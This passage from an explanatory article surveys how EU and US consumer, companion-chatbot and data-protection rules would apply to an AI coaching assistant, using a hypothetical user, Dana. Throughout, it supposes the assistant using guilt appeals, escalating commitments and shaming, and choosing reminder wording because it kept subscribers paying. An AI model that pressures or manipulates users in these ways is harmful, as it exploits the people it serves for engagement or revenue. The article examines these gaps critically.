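The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, which would address manipulative and addictive design, difficult cancellations, and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. It scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. As of December 2026, the act is not law, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on any proposal before it could take effect.

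The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Federal law requires companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and made it hard to cancel. These rules could apply to Dana's Premium plan, but not to an assistant that quotes an old goal without selling anything.

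### Companion chatbots in American states

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Companions must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours if it continues. The law applies to systems designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. A warm, talkative coach might meet that definition, but a general assistant sold for productivity probably wouldn't, even if Dana used it in the same way.

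California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires similar suicide-prevention procedures and a disclosure that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. If the company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators removed a provision that would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people using the chatbot.

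Neither law prohibits a coach from using guilt appeals or escalating commitments with an adult. Dana already knows that her assistant is software, so a reminder every three hours would do little about the pressure she feels. Other states considered chatbot bills in 2026, including some about manipulative techniques that keep minors talking.

### What no rule covers

None of these rules sets an expiry date for a stated goal. The EU's data protection law comes closest, because it lets companies keep personal data only as long as they need it for the purpose they collected it for. Dana can also ask the company to correct or delete what it has stored. But if the purpose is to help her become a nurse, the company can argue that it needs her January message until she says otherwise. The law also deals more with whether the company may keep the message than with how much weight the assistant should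 give it in March.

There is also no general limit on how often an assistant may raise the same goal after a user has ignored it. The directive's list bans persistent, unwanted sales messages, but a reminder to study isn't one. None of these rules clearly requires a company to tell Dana that it chose a reminder's wording because that version kept the most people subscribed.

The rules are also weak where pressure takes people's time rather than their money. Suppose Dana pays for a year in advance, and the assistant then shames her into studying every Tuesday for a qualification she no longer wants. The company has sold her nothing new, the harm is hard to measure, and she may never complain.
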